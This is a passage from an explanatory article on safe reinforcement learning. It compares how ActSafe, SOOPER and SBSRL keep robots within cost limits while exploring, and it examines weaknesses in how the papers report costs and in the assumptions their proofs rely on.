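The route between the tyres may be the best one, but the car doesn't yet know enough to show that it is safe. If the car always takes the most rewarding route it can show is safe, it will keep driving close to the tyres and may never learn enough about the gap between them.

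### ActSafe explores first and earns later

ActSafe, which appeared at a conference in 2025, needs at least one policy that already meets the cost limit. The dynamics are unknown, but the designer has to know how abruptly they and the cost can change, as well as the reward and cost of every state and action.

In its first phase, ActSafe ignores reward. It considers every model that fits the data so far and rules out any policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit in any of them. It then picks the remaining policy with the greatest total uncertainty, which in the example means driving along the far wall. The data from each trip rule out some of the models. If the highest plausible cost of driving between the tyres falls from 14 to below 10, that route becomes available too. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward while keeping the worst-case expected cost within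 the same limit.

For Gaussian processes, under assumptions similar to those for the rover, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that the final policy is nearly as good as the best one the system could reach by expanding step by step from its initial safe policies. But the number of exploratory episodes in the theorem grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

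The ActSafe paper tested this version on a simulated pendulum with a speed limit and on a cart that balances a pole and must stay near the centre of its track. Finding the worst plausible model exactly is too hard, so the method simulated random outcomes and used the one with the highest safety cost, although this can miss a worse one. ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration on either task. A version that planned with only the average prediction was unsafe, although it earned more reward in the end.

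For robots that steer by camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of networks. They added a multiple of the networks' disagreement to the predicted cost, and chose the multiple by hand. They ran this version in Safety Gym for 5 million steps. During a warm-up of 200,000 steps, the robot collected data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. The warm-up took up 4 per cent of the run and lasted 200 full episodes, which is almost an hour of driving for a robot that acts 60 times a second. As and colleagues suggest that engineers could carry out the warm-up under supervision.

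After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the limit much less than three earlier methods, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. On three harder tasks, in which the robot received little reward until it reached its goal, ActSafe exceeded the limit once. These results show that pessimism can greatly reduce violations even when the uncertainty is only an estimate, but the neural version still had some violations, unlike the version with Gaussian processes, which had none.

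### SOOPER hands over to a backup policy

ActSafe's exploratory phase can collect very little reward, because the robot goes wherever its model is most uncertain. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which explores and collects reward at the same time. It starts with a cautious backup policy, which engineers can train in a simulator or on recorded data. This policy must meet the cost limit in every model that the engineers consider plausible at the start. The proof also assumes that from every state the backup's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy. The backup must therefore be able to take over safely from any state, not only the starting state.

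Before each action, SOOPER adds three quantities: the cost so far in this episode, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the backup, and an extra amount for the model's uncertainty. If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the action; otherwise, the backup takes over. Suppose the limit is 10 and the car's cost so far is 6. On familiar ground, the predicted cost is 2 and the extra amount is 1, so the total is 9 and the car takes the action. On unfamiliar ground, the predicted cost is still 2 but the extra amount is 3, so the total is 11 and the backup takes over.

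Whenever an action passes this test, the backup can take over at the next step and still keep the expected total within the limit. The car can therefore head towards the gap between the tyres and turn away if the risk becomes too high. This gives it data from a route that ActSafe would have ruled out.

SOOPER chooses its next policy by planning in its learned model, where a run ends whenever the backup would take over. The planner then adds a low estimate of what the backup would earn from that point. Suppose the car would earn 30 points on the way to the gap, and the backup at least 25 more. The plan scores 55, less than the 60 for driving close to the tyres, but a bonus for uncertainty can still make it the better choice. Ending the run lets an ordinary learning algorithm handle a constrained problem, as in the method that treats constraints as terminations.

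Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also show that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the dynamics are regular enough to learn from limited data. This result is stronger than ActSafe's because it limits how much reward the robot loses while learning.

The proof requires an impractically large allowance for uncertainty. Suppose a robot has seven state variables, a discount factor of 0.99 and process noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the cost per step and the kernel are at most 1 and the confidence bounds are two standard deviations wide, the published formula multiplies uncertainty by about 7,200. An uncertainty of 0.01 at a single step then adds 72 to the predicted cost, almost three times Safety Gym's limit for a whole episode. The backup would be in control almost all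 the time. For the neural version, Wendl and colleagues tried several smaller multipliers and found that raising the multiplier made safety more reliable but reduced reward.

The researchers trained backup policies in simulators with altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or different friction, and then let SOOPER learn with the true dynamics. SOOPER met the limit on every task, including a walking humanoid and navigation in Safety Gym, and its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so. It also stayed within the limits when the researchers disturbed each command by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

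Part of this success comes from what the backup has already learned about the task. In one test, the researchers halved the radius of the goal a robot had to reach. SOOPER, using a backup trained on the larger goal, learned faster than an earlier method, SAILR, using a backup that only braked. Braking kept the robot safe but did not help it find the goal. Two versions that learned their main policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes.

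Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost that depended on the car's kinetic energy at impact, and leaving the arena added a further cost. In five training runs with a backup from a simulator, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and by the end the car earned about twice as much reward as the backup. The average cost also stayed within the limit in another five runs, which used a backup trained on 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of real driving.

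### SBSRL checks a plan in several possible worlds

Ideally, a pessimistic planner would find the worst of infinitely many plausible models, but this is usually too hard to compute. ActSafe approximates the search, and SOOPER replaces it with an added penalty for uncertainty. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces SBSRL, which instead draws a limited number of models at random and requires each policy to meet the safety constraint in all of them.

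Suppose the designer samples four models of the cart, with brakes that deliver 1.6, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.3 m/s². To stop from 4 m/s in all four, the cart has to start braking 5 metres from the edge. If the real brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², it needs 5.3 metres, so a cart that is safe in all four models can still go over the edge. SBSRL therefore tightens the cost limit to cover the difference between the true dynamics and the closest sampled model.

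SBSRL starts with a prior model, from a simulator or recorded data, and a known bound on that model's error. It also requires that at least one policy stay below the cost limit by some margin in every model the bound allows. As the robot collects data, SBSRL adjusts its sampled models to keep them within the current confidence bounds.

The method makes exploration a constraint too. The robot follows the most rewarding safe policy whose total uncertainty is above a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the car in the example drives close to the tyres, since this route earns a high reward and the car can still learn something from it. With a threshold of 5, it has to drive along the far wall. When no safe policy reaches the threshold, the robot stops exploring and keeps the most rewarding safe policy. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance how many episodes to use for exploration, as ActSafe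 requires, or balance a bonus against the reward, as in SOOPER.

Vignola and colleagues prove for Gaussian processes that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and exploration ends after finitely many episodes. The final policy is then nearly as good as the best policy that has some safety margin and that the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. SBSRL, like the rover at the ravine, may miss a better policy that it could reach only through unsafe ones.

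The theorem requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the truth everywhere. Suppose the robot has four state variables, a random sample has a 5 per cent chance of staying within the chosen tolerance of the prior model for each variable, and the theorem's bound on the prior model's error is 2. The robot then needs about 1.4 billion samples for 95 per cent confidence. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their tests with Gaussian processes and five networks in the neural version. They describe the theoretical number as a worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

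The tolerance also has to be very small. In an episode of 100 steps with costs of at most 1 per step and noise of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.001 would require tightening the limit by 200, twice the highest total cost the robot could incur. A tolerance of 0.000005 would reduce this to 1 but require even more samples.

In the tests with Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the limits on the pendulum and the cart with a pole, while a version that checked only the average model violated them on both. Most of these tests used a new random error at every time step instead of keeping each sampled model fixed. The theorem does not cover this shortcut, but SBSRL also had no violations in tests with the kind of sampling it does cover.

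According to the paper, its theorems do not apply to the neural version, because nothing ensures that any network in the ensemble is close to the truth. The paper reports that on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs on each, this version stayed safe throughout training and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER. In a test of different ensemble sizes on one task, five networks were enough to keep the robot safe, while larger ensembles stayed further from the limit but earned slightly less reward.

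Vignola and colleagues then used the same race car set-up as Wendl and colleagues. After collecting 25,000 real steps with a safe but mediocre policy, they let SBSRL learn for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The limit was 15 units of kinetic energy lost in collisions per episode, which allows the car to touch a tyre lightly. The average cost stayed within the limit throughout. A version that started from the same data but used only the average of the networks' cost predictions had higher costs. This comparison is the best evidence here that checking each network separately improves safety on a real machine, though there were only three runs.

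### What the reported costs leave out

For these tests on the real car, the researchers report average costs but no collision counts, and an average can hide a bad run. If an episode has a cost of 5 in two training runs and 30 in a third, the average is 13.3, which is within a limit of 15 even though the third run reached twice that limit.

| Test | How the researchers measured cost |
|---|---|
| ActSafe in Safety Gym | Average of 50 episodes after each round of training |
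| SOOPER on simulated tasks | Highest average cost during training, usually over 128 test runs of each policy |
| SOOPER on the race car | Average over five training runs |
| SBSRL on the race car | Average over three training runs |

These averages match what the theorems guarantee, but they are weak evidence about rare accidents. Even if none of SBSRL's 225 episodes on the car had exceeded the limit, and the risk had been the same in each, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk was below 1.3 per cent per episode.

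Some researchers measure safety only after training. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) train a network to recognise dangerous actions and replace them with safer ones. With the best settings, their filter kept a simulated car out of a forbidden zone in every test episode. But the network learned where the danger was from training runs in which the car entered the zone. Their theorem also requires exact values, for which the right threshold between safe and dangerous actions is 0. With learned values, they chose a threshold of about 67 by trial and error.

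The count can also start too late. ActSafe's warm-up comes before the robot has to be safe. In SBSRL's simulated tests, the initial data came from a policy that Vignola and colleagues describe as potentially unsafe. A backup trained in a simulator avoids real crashes, but only if the engineers know roughly how the simulator differs from the real machine. On the race car, the team could collect safe data because it already had a policy that drove acceptably. Anyone using these methods on a new robot has to find such a policy first.

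All three systems also rely on restarts. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that restarts are difficult in practice, and both their paper and SOOPER's leave learning without them to future work. A collision with a tyre adds to the cost but doesn't destroy the car or end its training. The experiments show that a robot can keep collisions light while it learns, which is easier than surviving when the first collision is fatal. Yarden As and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich also co-authored all three papers, so the evidence comes from closely connected teams.

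In the main proofs, the robot knows the cost of every state and action and only has to learn how it moves. Wendl and colleagues extend their proof to unknown costs, provided the robot's model of cost also has correct confidence bounds. The neural versions of SOOPER and SBSRL learn the cost from data, which works for tyres that a car can touch lightly but not for a sheer drop.
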